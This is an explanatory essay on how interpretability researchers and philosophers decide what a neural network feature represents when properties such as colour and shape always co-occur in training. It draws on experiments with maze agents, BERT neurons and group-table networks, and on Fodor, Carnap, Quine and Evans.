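# Internal mechanism and input-output behaviour as grounds for what a neural network feature represents

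## The problem of two properties that always occur together in training

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern how strongly each part affects the next, until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, it is an open question what the parts between input and output are doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this question by examining a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. They often conclude that a neuron, or some other internal quantity, "represents" something, such as a curve, a dog's head or the colour blue.

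Suppose a network is trained on pictures of simple objects in which every red object is round and every round object is red. A researcher then finds a neuron in the middle of the network that is active only on the red round objects. She could call it a red detector or a roundness detector, since both names fit every training picture. Only objects missing from the training set, such as a red cube or a green ball, would fit one name and not the other. Until the network is shown such an object, perhaps nothing could make it true that the neuron represents red rather than roundness.

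Researchers sometimes make two properties occur together on purpose. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image datasets in which the experimenter can control how strongly shape and colour are correlated, up to a perfect correlation. Weaker correlations also arise by accident. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) mention an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and another that labelled skin lesions malignant when a ruler appeared next to them in the photograph.

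### A feature and its content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for two things, which makes the problem hard to state. A feature can be a part of the network, such as a neuron that detects curves, or a property of the picture, such as the curve. In a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams found single papers that use the word both ways, including two of the best known in the field. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two with terms from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal thing that represents, and the *content* is the external condition it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

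Here, "feature" means the vehicle of content, a quantity inside a network that may represent something. It may be the activation of one neuron, which is the number the neuron outputs for a given input, or the activation along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations. The feature's *content* is the property or variable it represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define features in a similarly neutral way, as subspaces of the space of a network's internal states, and leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace means anything. This neutral definition lets us refer to the neuron in the example without first deciding that it represents red.

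The example differs from polysemanticity, a better-known difficulty with which it is easily confused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts, each on its own set of inputs, and affects the network's behaviour in connection with both. Williams quotes a description of one such neuron, which responds to cats' faces and also to the fronts of cars. A researcher can discover this by sorting the pictures that activate the neuron into cats and cars. In the red and round example, sorting cannot separate the two properties, because every activating picture has both.

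Philosophers of mind have faced a similar problem, which Landau and Keren (2026) retell from the work of Jerry Fodor in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog. If it represents dogs because dogs cause it, we still have to explain why it doesn't represent the light reflected from the dog or the image on the retina, which also occur every time. Now suppose a horse in poor lighting sets off the same state. We then have to explain why the state represents *dog* and was mistaken about the horse, rather than representing *dog or badly lit horse* and making no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Two properties that always occur together in training, such as red and round, are more like the dog and its reflected light than the dog and the horse, because both are present on every occasion and no error has occurred yet.

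### The example in symbols

Let *c* = 1 if the object is red and 0 if it is not, and let *s* = 1 if it is round and 0 if it is not. Each input is a pair (*c*, *s*), and training includes two of the four possible pairs. Let *h* = 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is inactive.

| Input (*c*, *s*) | Object | In training? | Value of *h* seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | neither red nor round | yes | 0 |
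| (0,1) | round, not red | no | none |
| (1,0) | red, not round | no | none |
| (1,1) | red and round | yes | 1 |

Because *c* and *s* take the same value on every training input, they are *coinciding variables*. Four rules for computing *h* from *c* and *s* agree with the two values in the table.

The *training extension* of a feature, *T*, is the set of training inputs on which it is active. For *h*, that set is {(1,1)}. The *total extension*, *E*, is the set of all possible inputs on which the feature would be active, given the network's weights. If *D* is the set of training inputs, then *T* = *E* ∩ *D*. So the total extension of *h* includes (1,1) and excludes (0,0), but its activity on the training inputs doesn't determine whether *E* includes (1,0) or (0,1).

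In real networks, activations usually come in degrees, so someone has to choose a cutoff above which a feature counts as active. The example's four inputs are easy to list, but the total extension of a feature in an image network is a subset of all possible images. The networks that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained take images of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, which gives 256 to the power of 12,288 possible images. The example also supplies *c* and *s* as inputs, whereas a network that starts from pixels receives colour more or less directly but has to compute shape.

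A *distribution shift* is a change that introduces kinds of input absent from training. The relevant kind here is an input on which the two variables that coincided in training differ, so that their values are (1,0) or (0,1).

The table leaves out everything inside the network except *h*. The parts that feed into *h* are *upstream* of it, and the parts that take *h* as input and eventually produce the output are *downstream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they give rise to some phenomenon. In the same spirit, the *mechanism* of a feature is the causal structure through which the network computes and uses the feature. Two networks can produce the same output on every training input while their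 mechanisms differ.

### Three questions about the same feature

"We don't know whether this neuron detects red or round" can express at least three different worries: how the neuron will respond to a red cube, what it represents, and what anyone can find out before the network is shown a red cube. People easily confuse these, and can mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

The value of *h* on (1,0) is the least mysterious of the three. Once training has stopped, the weights are fixed, and in a network that computes without randomness they determine the value of *h* on every input, including the red cube, whether or not anyone has tried it. The training data alone do not determine that value, because training can end in many different sets of weights that do equally well on the data.

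Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents, networks that choose actions, to find their way through small mazes to a yellow line, so "yellow" and "line" always occurred together in training. They then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. Di Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that agents in this position go for the gem, which suggests that they learned the colour and ignored the shape. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents, whose training differed only in the random seed (which set their starting weights and the mazes they saw), strongly preferred the yellow gem, though several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem.

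Their proposed explanation is based on how the agents receive colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that learned to use the green grid will head for a green line, and may appear to be choosing by shape. When the experimenters removed the background textures and offered a red line against a green one, the agents that had a preference split roughly evenly. The explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between the two lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), and one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Still, the experiment shows that agents whose training runs differ only by seed can behave differently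 on inputs that separate the coinciding variables. It also shows that more variables may coincide than the experimenter first thought of, since colour and shape were the obvious pair but much of the variation was between the red and green components of yellow.

All of that concerns behaviour. Which property a feature represents is a separate question, and it is disputed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a project that starts from the computational facts about a system (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment) and works out what the system believes and wants. The project would be pointless if a list of those facts already stated what the system believes and wants. Two researchers could run the toy network on all four inputs, agree on every value of *h*, and still disagree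 about whether *h* represents red.

One reason is that representation seems to leave room for error. Millière and Buckner report that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an internal state that represents something should carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting it. If a feature can misrepresent, its failure to activate on a red object doesn't prove that it never represented red, since it may be a red detector that missed one. There is also no universally accepted theory of content to settle the question. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) maintains that a unit's content remains highly under-determined even when the unit correlates with some definite feature of reality. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts a similar charge by Fodor against theories that appeal to a state's function.

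What an analyst can know beforehand depends on her access to the network. If she has the toy network and its weights, she can feed in (1,0) and read off *h*. Chalmers notes that AI systems are unusually open to this sort of inspection, since researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm and of what it would do under various conditions. With a large network, the difficulty is knowing which inputs to try. She may have no pictures of red cubes, or she may not have thought of the contrast that matters, like anyone who first thought of the maze agents in terms of colour and shape. One remedy is to supply the missing inputs. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) describes a test in which a model sees three objects of the same colour and shape under an invented category name, and then has to say whether the name applies to objects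 that match in colour only or in shape only. The test reveals how the model generalises, but only by showing it objects in which the two properties no longer occur together.

Joshi and colleagues make the limit precise using identifiability, a notion from statistics. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available evidence is enough to determine it. Otherwise, the evidence leaves an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that it cannot distinguish. Their example is a method that recovers concepts from a language model by comparing pairs of texts. If the tone of the texts changes every time the topic changes, the method will recover something that reflects neither tone nor topic separately. They compare the analyst to someone holding two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet immediately reveals the difference. That difference was there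 all along, so failing to identify a property doesn't prove that there was nothing to identify. Philosophers dispute whether content is like magnetism in this respect.

### Two families of answer

On the first family of theories, what a feature represents depends only on which inputs activate it. A neuron that typically fires in response to cats represents cats, and a visual neuron that fires when an edge of a certain orientation is present represents edges of that orientation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes a recent definition by Freiesleben that requires a part of a model that represents a concept to activate when the input contains instances of that concept. The theories differ over which inputs count. Some that Chalmers surveys rely on the correlations that held while the system was evolving or learning, which for *h* means the training extension. One could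 instead use the total extension, so that untried inputs also help determine the content, even though nobody has yet observed what the feature does on them. In either case, the content does not depend on how the network computes the activation or how the activation affects later processing.

In the second family of views, what a feature represents depends on the mechanism, meaning what the network computes the feature from, what downstream parts do with it, or both. Landau and Keren, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, write that content depends partly on "what the system is set up to do with that state". Chalmers gives a corresponding experiment. If amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. He also distinguishes the information a state carries from the use a system makes of it. This distinction doesn't quite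 match the two families, because by information he means correlation with things in the world, while the upstream half of a mechanism consists of causal connections inside the network. On a mechanistic view, two features with the same training extension can differ in content before any red cube appears, if their connections differ in the right way. The most exact version of the view, causal abstraction, relies on interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs the network on one input while setting an internal part to the value it takes on another input.

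## Content as the set of inputs that activate a feature

On an extensional account of content, a feature represents a property if the set of inputs that activate the feature matches the set of inputs that have the property.

The account has three versions, which differ in the range of inputs they cover. On the *training-extension account*, a feature represents a property if the training inputs with that property are exactly the members of the feature's training extension, *T*. The *corpus account* makes the same comparison on another collection of inputs, usually a more varied one, that a researcher has gathered for the purpose. The *total-extension account* uses all possible inputs, so a feature represents a property only if its total extension, *E*, contains all and only the possible inputs with that property.

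### The rules that fit the training data

In the toy example, the values of *h* for the red cube and the green ball are missing. Each could be 0 or 1, so four rules fit the training data.

| Rule for *h* | (0,0), in training | (1,1), in training | (1,0), red cube | (0,1), green ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both red and round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red or round or both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

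On the training-extension account, all four properties have an equal claim to be the content of *h*. "Red and round" (the third row of the table) fits every activating picture, but it is no safer a choice than the other three. It implies that *h* will be 0 on a red cube, and the training pictures support this no better than they support the other rules. The account therefore leaves the content indeterminate between the four.

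The number of rules grows very fast with the number of properties. If there are *n* yes-or-no properties, an input can combine them in 2^*n* ways, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination. If training includes *k* distinct combinations, it settles *k* of these values and leaves 2^*n* − *k* open, so the number of rules that fit is

2^(2^*n* − *k*).

With two properties and two training rows, this gives 2^(4 − 2) = 4 rules. Suppose the red round objects are also shiny and all the others are dull. Three properties now coincide and there are still two training rows, so 2^(8 − 2) = 64 rules fit. With ten coinciding properties, 2^1022 rules fit, a number with 308 digits, and very few of those rules have short names in English.

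This count includes every rule consistent with the data, whether or not a network would learn it. Training favours some rules over others, so the rules that people can name might also be the ones that networks learn. One experiment tested something close to this on small networks that learned the multiplication tables of groups. A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few laws. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. Another group, A5×Z/2Z, also has 120 elements. It consists of the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, each paired with either 0 or 1.

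The researchers matched the elements of the two groups so that they could compare the multiplication tables cell by cell. The two operations gave the same answer in 7,920 of the 14,400 cells, or 55%. The researchers trained 100 networks on those cells alone, varying only the random seed. The remaining cells correspond to the red cubes and green balls, because the two operations give different answers there.

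About 4% of the networks learned the whole table for S5, and about 6% learned the whole table for A5×Z/2Z. The other 90% or so fitted the training cells but followed neither operation on the rest. The difference between four networks and six is too small to show which group networks learn more often. The researchers also trained 10,000 networks on two smaller groups, S4 and A4×Z/2Z, which have 24 elements each. Of these networks, 6.5% learned S4 and 0.5% learned A4×Z/2Z, a clear difference, while 93% learned neither.

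Memorisation of the training cells can't fully explain the networks that learned neither operation, at least for the larger groups. Networks trained on a random 60% of the cells on which S5 and A5×Z/2Z agree always learned to get the other 40% right as well. So they had learned something general about the shared cells, though most still departed from both tables elsewhere. Their answers there varied a good deal and in general weren't simple mixtures of the two operations. The researchers suspect that some of these networks found simple rules that nobody has recognised.

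An analyst who had to decide whether one of these networks had learned S5 or A5×Z/2Z would usually have been wrong with either answer. Results may differ on other tasks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that networks trained on an ambiguous parenthesis task did cluster around systematic rules. Both experiments measured the output of whole networks, and the activation of a single feature might behave differently. But a feature's activation is also a function of the input, and there is no obvious reason why it should be more likely than the output to follow a rule we have a name for. Even after testing a feature on a red cube, an analyst may find that neither "red" nor "round" is the right answer.

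### Labels from a wider corpus

Researchers who label features in language models usually rely on a version of the corpus account. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes the standard procedure. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other samples, and the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the description's score. The labels therefore depend only on what activates the feature, not on whether the feature affects the model's behaviour.

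A label of this kind can depend heavily on the choice of corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on about 625,000 sentences from four sources. For each source, they picked out the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from novels included descriptions of characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

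Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top activators or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources. The same thing happened when Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced neurons with random directions. Part of their explanation is that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's internal space, and each source occupies its own region of that space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other and differ from source to source.

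If content is whatever the activating sentences in the corpus have in common, then neuron 221 stopped representing songs and started representing historical events when a researcher switched corpora, even though the network hadn't changed. A defender of the corpus account could reply that ten sentences are a tiny part of a neuron's extension, and that the fault lies with labels based on the strongest activations. Another result from Bolukbasi and colleagues partly supports this reply. They counted how often common words appeared at different levels of a neuron's activation. In 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four sources, far more than chance would produce. So some directions in BERT do track something across corpora.

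The natural remedy is a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes experiments on the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, with each set of prompts drawn from at least two of them. Consistent behaviour across such a mixture is better evidence than consistent behaviour on Quora alone. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Variety also doesn't help with coinciding variables unless it includes inputs in which they differ. Adding more pictures of red balls, even in every setting and style, would not separate red from round.

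It is also unclear what a good label is evidence of. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the labelling procedure to language models that had learned nothing. They took the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They extracted features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few units out of a much larger set. Each unit counts as a feature. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues measured how well it could use a label to identify the pieces of text, or *tokens*, that activated the feature.

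Trained and random models often had similar scores, particularly among the larger models. The scores weren't high for trivial reasons, because a control model, in which each occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers, scored near chance. But features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found anything of interest in a trained model, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing of interest.

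The labels from the random models were correct, because if a feature is active on only one token, that token's name accurately describes the feature's extension. An extensionalist can conclude that the feature represents that token, even though training didn't put the feature there and the model's predictions are useless. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd must think that representation requires more than a matching extension. The experiment shows that even a random model can have features with readable labels, but it doesn't prove that representation requires more.

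### Searching for inputs on which the candidates disagree

If a corpus contains no red cubes, one can look for some elsewhere. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) describes a method, ACE, that does this automatically. The method starts with labelled examples in which two concepts always coincide and a second, unlabelled set in which they sometimes differ. It trains two classifiers at once. Both must label the first set correctly, but they are rewarded for giving opposite answers on part of the second.

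The important choice is which part. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities with which the two classifiers answer "yes" to some unlabelled picture. If the classifiers answer independently, the probability that the first says yes and the second says no is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂).

The method ranks the unlabelled pictures by this number and trains the classifiers to be more confident in their opposite answers on the top-ranked ones. It then does the same with the roles reversed. Small accidental differences between the classifiers grow until, ideally, one classifies by colour and the other by shape. The method lets the classifiers agree on all other pictures, such as those of red balls.

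Someone has to decide how long the top of the list should be, which amounts to assuming a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of images and text, with true shares ranging from 10% to 100%. With an assumed minimum of 10%, it outperformed two earlier methods and ordinary training when the true share was also 10%. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did best when the true share was 50% or more and did badly when it was lower. In a separate test on photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background usually but not always matched the bird, one classifier identified the bird in 92.8% of cases and the other identified the background in 90.7%, although both had received only bird labels. (Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and another author work, partly funded the research, and the method has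 a patent pending.)

ACE produces new classifiers and doesn't examine the features of an existing network, but the pictures on which its classifiers disagree are the ones the analyst of *h* needs. She can run her own network on them and read off the activation without any labels. She can't tell from the disagreement alone which of the two classifiers follows the concept she had in mind, so she needs a few labels for that.

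The search can fail in two ways. The unlabelled pictures may not include any that separate red from round, so no method of ranking them will find one. Or the classifiers may disagree about something else. Daniels and colleagues warn that classifiers can come to differ over unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. There is much room for this because, by the formula for counting rules, the number of candidates may run to hundreds of digits, and two classifiers give the analyst only two of them.

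### The total extension and the possibility of error

Searching for more inputs extends what the analyst knows about *h*, but the total-extension account bases content on the complete set of inputs that would activate it, including those nobody will ever try. Its advantage over the other two versions is that what *h* represents doesn't depend on anyone's choice of corpus. Suppose the weights of one network would make *h* active on red cubes and inactive on green balls, while the weights of another would do the opposite. On the training-extension account, the two features have the same content. On the total-extension account, the first represents red and the second represents round, even before anyone has shown either network a cube.

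The drawback of the total-extension account is that it leaves no room for error. A feature makes a mistake if it is active on an input that lacks the property it represents, or inactive on an input that has it. Neither can happen if that property is defined as the one shared by all and only the members of *E*. Suppose *h* is active on every red object and also on green balls in very dim light. We would like to say that *h* represents red and that its activation on the green balls is a mistake. On the total-extension account, *h* instead represents *red, or a green ball in dim light*, and makes no mistakes.

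The dim green ball raises the same problem as the badly lit horse, Fodor's disjunction problem. The philosopher Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that the problem doesn't depend on mistakes. A thought about platypuses can lead to a thought about cows without any error, yet if a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it, the meaning of the cow symbol would have to include platypus thoughts. Similarly, a language model's feature for dogs might well be active on the question "What kind of animal is Fido?", but it would be odd to infer that the feature represents *dogs or questions about Fido*.

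An extensionalist could deny that features make mistakes. A thermostat has a switch that closes below a certain temperature, and we can describe exactly when it closes without attributing beliefs to it. On this view, "*h* represents red" is shorthand for a description of *E*, and if the description fails on dim green balls, we should correct it. This position is consistent, and it may be all that anyone needs to predict what a feature will do. But it gives up the possibility of misrepresentation, which most theories of representation require, and it removes the difference between a red detector that sometimes fails and a perfect detector of something more complicated.

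A more common response in practice is to accept imperfect labels. A label that predicts most of a feature's activations scores well, and the researcher can treat the rest as errors in the feature's activation. This could become a theory on which a feature represents the property that best fits the set of inputs that activate it. But unless the candidate properties are restricted, the best fit will always be a complicated disjunction that covers exactly those inputs. The theory must therefore exclude such properties, perhaps for being too complex, and the set of inputs gives no reason to exclude them.

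### Restricting the extension to normal conditions

Several philosophers have tried to explain how a mental state can misrepresent something by counting only the state's causes under normal conditions. Dennis Stampe introduced the idea in 1977 with the example of tree rings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Twelve rings mean that a tree was twelve years old when it died if the weather was normal, because a tree may not grow a ring in a very bad year. Likewise, a mental state may represent dogs because only dogs cause it in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way. If a fox causes it at dusk, the state still represents dogs, and the person has made a mistake.

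For *h*, this means comparing the extensions only on a set *N* of normal inputs. If normal inputs are those that resemble the training data, *N* includes red balls but no red cubes or green balls, and four rules again fit equally well, as they did with the training extension. So *N* has to include objects that the network never saw in training while excluding the dim pictures that fool it. "Well-lit pictures of single objects" would meet both requirements, but counting those pictures as the normal ones needs a justification that doesn't assume *h* represents red.

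Even if a defender of the account finds a good reason for this choice of *N*, the normal inputs do not determine which rule is the content of *h*. If we add a third property to the example, *d*, which is 1 if the light is dim, there are eight possible inputs, and the four with *d* = 0 are normal. On those four, *h* is active exactly when the object is red. By the same formula as before, 2^(8 − 4) = 16 rules agree with *h* on the normal inputs. One is *red*, whatever the light. Another is *red, or a green ball in dim light*, which is the rule *h* actually follows. A third is *red in good light*, on which every activation in dim light is a mistake.

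Fodor made two objections in 1984 that correspond to these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry illustrates them with dogs. If only dogs cause a mental state under normal conditions, the state could represent *dog under normal conditions* rather than *dog*. And even if we grant that it represents dogs under normal conditions, we still need a reason why it represents dogs, and not *dog or fox*, under abnormal ones.

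A better definition of "normal" seems unlikely to solve this problem. A purely extensional account can allow a feature to be wrong about an input only by leaving that input out of *N*. Exactly one rule fits when nothing is left out, and each combination of properties left out doubles the number of rules that fit. So whenever error is possible, at least two rules fit, and they disagree about what counts as an error. Choosing between them requires some other criterion, such as the simplicity of the rule, the purpose of the network or the way the network computes *h*.

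Fred Dretske proposed a related theory that seems well suited to neural networks, because it ties content to a period of learning. If a teacher trains a learner to respond to dogs, using only clear examples, then after training the response represents dogs, and any response to a fox is a mistake. One of Fodor's objections was that no definite moment separates learning from using what one has learned. This objection has less force for a network, because developers stop training at a definite step, though they may resume it later.

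His other objection also applies here. If the learner had met a fox just before the end of training, it would have set off the same response, so we could equally say that the learner had learned to respond to *dog or fox*. Similarly, whether a red cube shown to the network at the last step of training would have activated *h* depends on the weights at that moment, and the training that *h* did receive favours neither outcome. Appealing to what the teacher had in mind would make the feature's content depend on the content of the teacher's thoughts, which is the sort of thing the theory was supposed to explain. For a feature in the middle of a network, there may not even be a relevant intention, since the training labels record what the developers wanted the output to be, and usually nobody had any wishes about *h*.

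### Properties that coincide on every possible input

Some distinct properties apply to exactly the same possible inputs. For example, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. A feature that is active on exactly the equilateral triangles is therefore active on exactly the equiangular ones, so the total-extension account cannot determine which of the two properties the feature represents. Restricting the account to normal conditions doesn't help, because properties that coincide on all inputs also coincide on any subset of them.

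Such cases also arise outside geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and both called "jade". Any property of one that could cause a thought could also be found in the other. An image network faces an extreme form of the problem of the dog and its image on the retina, because its only inputs are pictures. If a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a stuffed dog match pixel for pixel, they are the same input. So no set of inputs corresponds to real dogs as opposed to things that look like them in a picture, and an extensional account can't give a feature the content *dog* in the narrower sense.

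An extensionalist might accept this more easily than losing the possibility of error. "Equilateral" and "equiangular" apply to exactly the same triangles, so a researcher who only wants to predict activations can use either word. But she loses a distinction that seems to concern the network itself. One network might compare the lengths of the sides and another might compare the angles, and the two could agree on every triangle while computing their answers quite differently.

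## Earlier arguments that inner structure separates rules with the same outputs

Philosophers of language were arguing about systems that reach the same answers by different routes long before anyone trained a network to recognise triangles. Their examples were mostly speakers and grammars, but the arguments for taking the difference seriously have a form that also suits networks:

1. Two systems can give the same output for every input.
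2. They can still differ in causal structure, that is, in which inner states produce which outputs.
3. The difference affects how the systems learn, how they break down and how they change.
4. So a description of what a system represents should follow its causal structure as well as its outputs.

The first two claims are easy to accept. For example, one calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a stored table. The third claim is empirical, and there is good evidence for it. The main problem is the step to the conclusion, because two things can break differently and still represent the same thing. A glued book and a sewn book, for instance, fall apart differently even if they contain the same text.

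### Carnap's robot

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagined two linguists studying the German of a man called Karl. They agree on every object to which Karl applies the word *Pferd*, but one translates it as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both translations fit the same objects. Carnap took the philosopher W. V. Quine to hold that nothing makes one translation right rather than the other. Carnap answered that a linguist can describe a unicorn to Karl, or show him a picture of one, and ask whether it is a *Pferd*.

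For Carnap, the meaning of a word for a speaker (its *intension*) is roughly the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Meaning is therefore a matter of the speaker's dispositions, and a disposition can be discovered in two ways. To find out how fast a car can accelerate, you can drive it, or you can study the engine and calculate the answer from the laws of physics. Nobody in 1955 could calculate a speaker's dispositions from the structure of the speaker's brain, so Carnap turned to a robot whose blueprint the investigator has.

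The robot has one input organ for viewing objects, another for reading descriptions on punched cards, and a third that receives a predicate, such as its word for "horse". It answers yes or no, or abstains. From the blueprint, the investigator may be able to calculate that the robot would say yes to exactly the objects with one property and no to exactly the objects with another. The boundary of the predicate's meaning then lies somewhere between those two properties. She can also calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn without having one to show it. Carnap considered this method more powerful than asking the robot questions, because one calculation can cover many cases.

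The method doesn't work for inputs that contradict the assumptions it relies on. To know that the robot's iron cogwheels won't melt, the investigator assumes that iron is solid at 60°F. If she then supposes that someone puts liquid iron at 60°F in front of the robot, her premises contradict each other and any answer follows. She can still calculate how the robot would respond to a card that describes such iron, since the card is an ordinary object.

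An analyst who has a network's weights is like Carnap's investigator. But Carnap used the blueprint only to work out what the robot would answer. If two robots with different blueprints gave the same answers to every possible question, their predicates would have the same meanings under his definition. His argument therefore shows that structure can reveal meaning, but not that meaning depends on structure.

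### Quine's two grammars

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different systems of grammar. The systems are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that they count exactly the same strings of words as well-formed sentences. The pupils end up sounding alike, and both grammars *fit* what every pupil says, but each grammar *guides* only the pupils who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly. To guide behaviour, the rule must play a part in causing it, and the speaker must know the rule and be able to state it.

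The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers took a position between the two. They held that native speakers who couldn't state any grammar still have a particular one implicitly in mind, and that a different grammar would be wrong even if it generated the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides the string *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, and another divides it into *A* and *BC*. Asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help, because the linguist hasn't yet explained what the question means.

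Quine thought a test might be possible, because speakers might be disposed to accept some transformations of a sentence, or some inferences from it, and not others. He demanded a link between implicit guidance and observable behaviour beyond judgements of which strings are well formed, since the grammars agree about those. The same demand applies to anyone who claims that a network follows one of two rules with identical outputs.

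### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, tried to meet this demand with a tiny language. It has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c*, ...) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H*, ...). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. *Fa* means that John is bald, *Ga* that John is happy, and *Fb* that Harry is bald.

One theory of the language, T1, lists the meanings of the 100 sentences. Another, T2, has 21 axioms. Ten specify whom the names denote, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and the last is that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the person named. These axioms entail everything on T1's list, so the two theories give every sentence the same meaning.

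Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows one theory rather than the other if the causes of her abilities correspond to that theory. A T1 speaker has 100 inner states, one for each sentence, while a T2 speaker has 20, one for each word. Two of these states work together whenever the T2 speaker understands a sentence, and each state helps to explain her understanding of ten sentences. Evans insisted that a disposition here means an underlying state that causes the behaviour, not just a regularity in what people do. Otherwise, anyone who understood all 100 sentences would count as knowing T2.

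The two speakers give the same answers until they learn, forget or correct something. Evans proposed tests of learning and loss, and in 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies added revision.

| Change | Speaker with 100 sentence entries (T1) | Speaker with word entries (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the 25 sentences made from five names and five predicates, then learns *Ff* and *Gf* | Understands 27 | Understands 30 |
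| Knows all 100, then loses one entry | Understands 99 | Understands 90 |
| Corrects one entry, such as who *a* is | One sentence changes meaning | Ten sentences change meaning |

In the learning test, the new name is *f*. The T2 speaker already has states for *H*, *I* and *J*, so once she works out whom *f* denotes, she understands *Hf*, *If* and *Jf* without having heard them. T1 gives no reason to expect this. One could add assumptions to T1, but they would have to explain why she understands exactly those three sentences. Evans therefore said that such learning would make T1 extremely implausible but wouldn't refute it. He thought a causal account of the speaker's nervous system would settle the matter.

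Davies added revision because of a case in which the pattern of loss is misleading, which the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells. A speaker stores all 100 entries separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and one supply failure can starve a whole row or column. After such a failure, she loses all ten sentences containing *a* at once, like someone who has forgotten a word, although she never had an entry for the word. Davies argued that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells. If she learns that *a* denotes someone else and corrects one cell, the other nine stay as they were.

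Revision also distinguishes T2 from a closer rival, which builds the rule of combination into each of the ten predicate entries and so needs only 20 axioms. The gap in the number of axioms is the "5% difference" in Davies's subtitle. A speaker who changed her mind about how names and predicates combine would make one correction under T2 and ten under the rival. The blog post expresses doubt that revision finally solves the problem, since someone might invent another version of the nutrient case in which corrections, too, spread for reasons unrelated to the information.

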